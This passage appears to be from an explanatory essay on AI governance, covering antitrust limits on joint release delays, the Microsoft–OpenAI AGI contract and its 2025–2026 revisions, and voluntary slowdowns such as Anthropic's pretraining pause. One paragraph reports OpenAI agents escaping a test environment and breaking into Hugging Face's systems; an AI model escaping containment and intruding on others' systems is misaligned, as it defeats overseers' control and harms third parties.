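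Antitrust law also limits what companies can offer the government. Suppose several developers are willing to give officials 90 days with each new model before releasing it, but none wants to wait while its rivals sell. Just Security warns that an agreement among them to wait might be illegal, even though the government would benefit.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the definition of AGI

Private contracts raise fewer antitrust problems when the parties are mainly a supplier and an investor. The best-known contract that deals with AGI is between OpenAI and Microsoft, which first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The contract gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. The exclusion was meant to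 let OpenAI's non-profit parent keep its most powerful technology out of an investor's control.

As OpenAI's income grew, more money depended on this definition. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft had strong reason to dispute the declaration. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. This financial test is far easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it doesn't measure whether a model is dangerous.

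OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. A panel of independent experts would now have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

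OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 however far the technology advances, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The payments therefore depend on a date and an amount, which the companies can check without a panel of experts.

So two companies with good lawyers and a court to settle their disputes gave up on tying the end of the payments to the arrival of AGI. A treaty that loosened its limits once AI reached a certain level of ability or safety would face the same difficulty, with more at stake.

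The contract is also a weak model for safety because Microsoft and OpenAI could rewrite it whenever both wanted to, and the public, which the original clause was supposed to protect, had no say. A promise to a public official is harder to discard. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, including that its directors would put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits on questions of safety and security.

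### Restraint without an agreement

Companies can also hold back on their own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Anthropic acted without an incident of its own to prompt it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more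 than a few months apart.

The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on the technology. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic put off one training run but continued its other research, so most of the work that leads to more capable AI went on as before.

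Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps doing it, because the delays accumulate from one model to the next. The wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

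Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay fully automated AI research by about two months. Amodei had written in September that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

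These forecasts are very uncertain, and they measure only delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worth more than the two or three days of delay. The pause also gives the company practice in stopping, but its rivals have promised nothing in return.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. His plan, which no company could carry out alone, is to pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States is serious, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly only if the talks fail.
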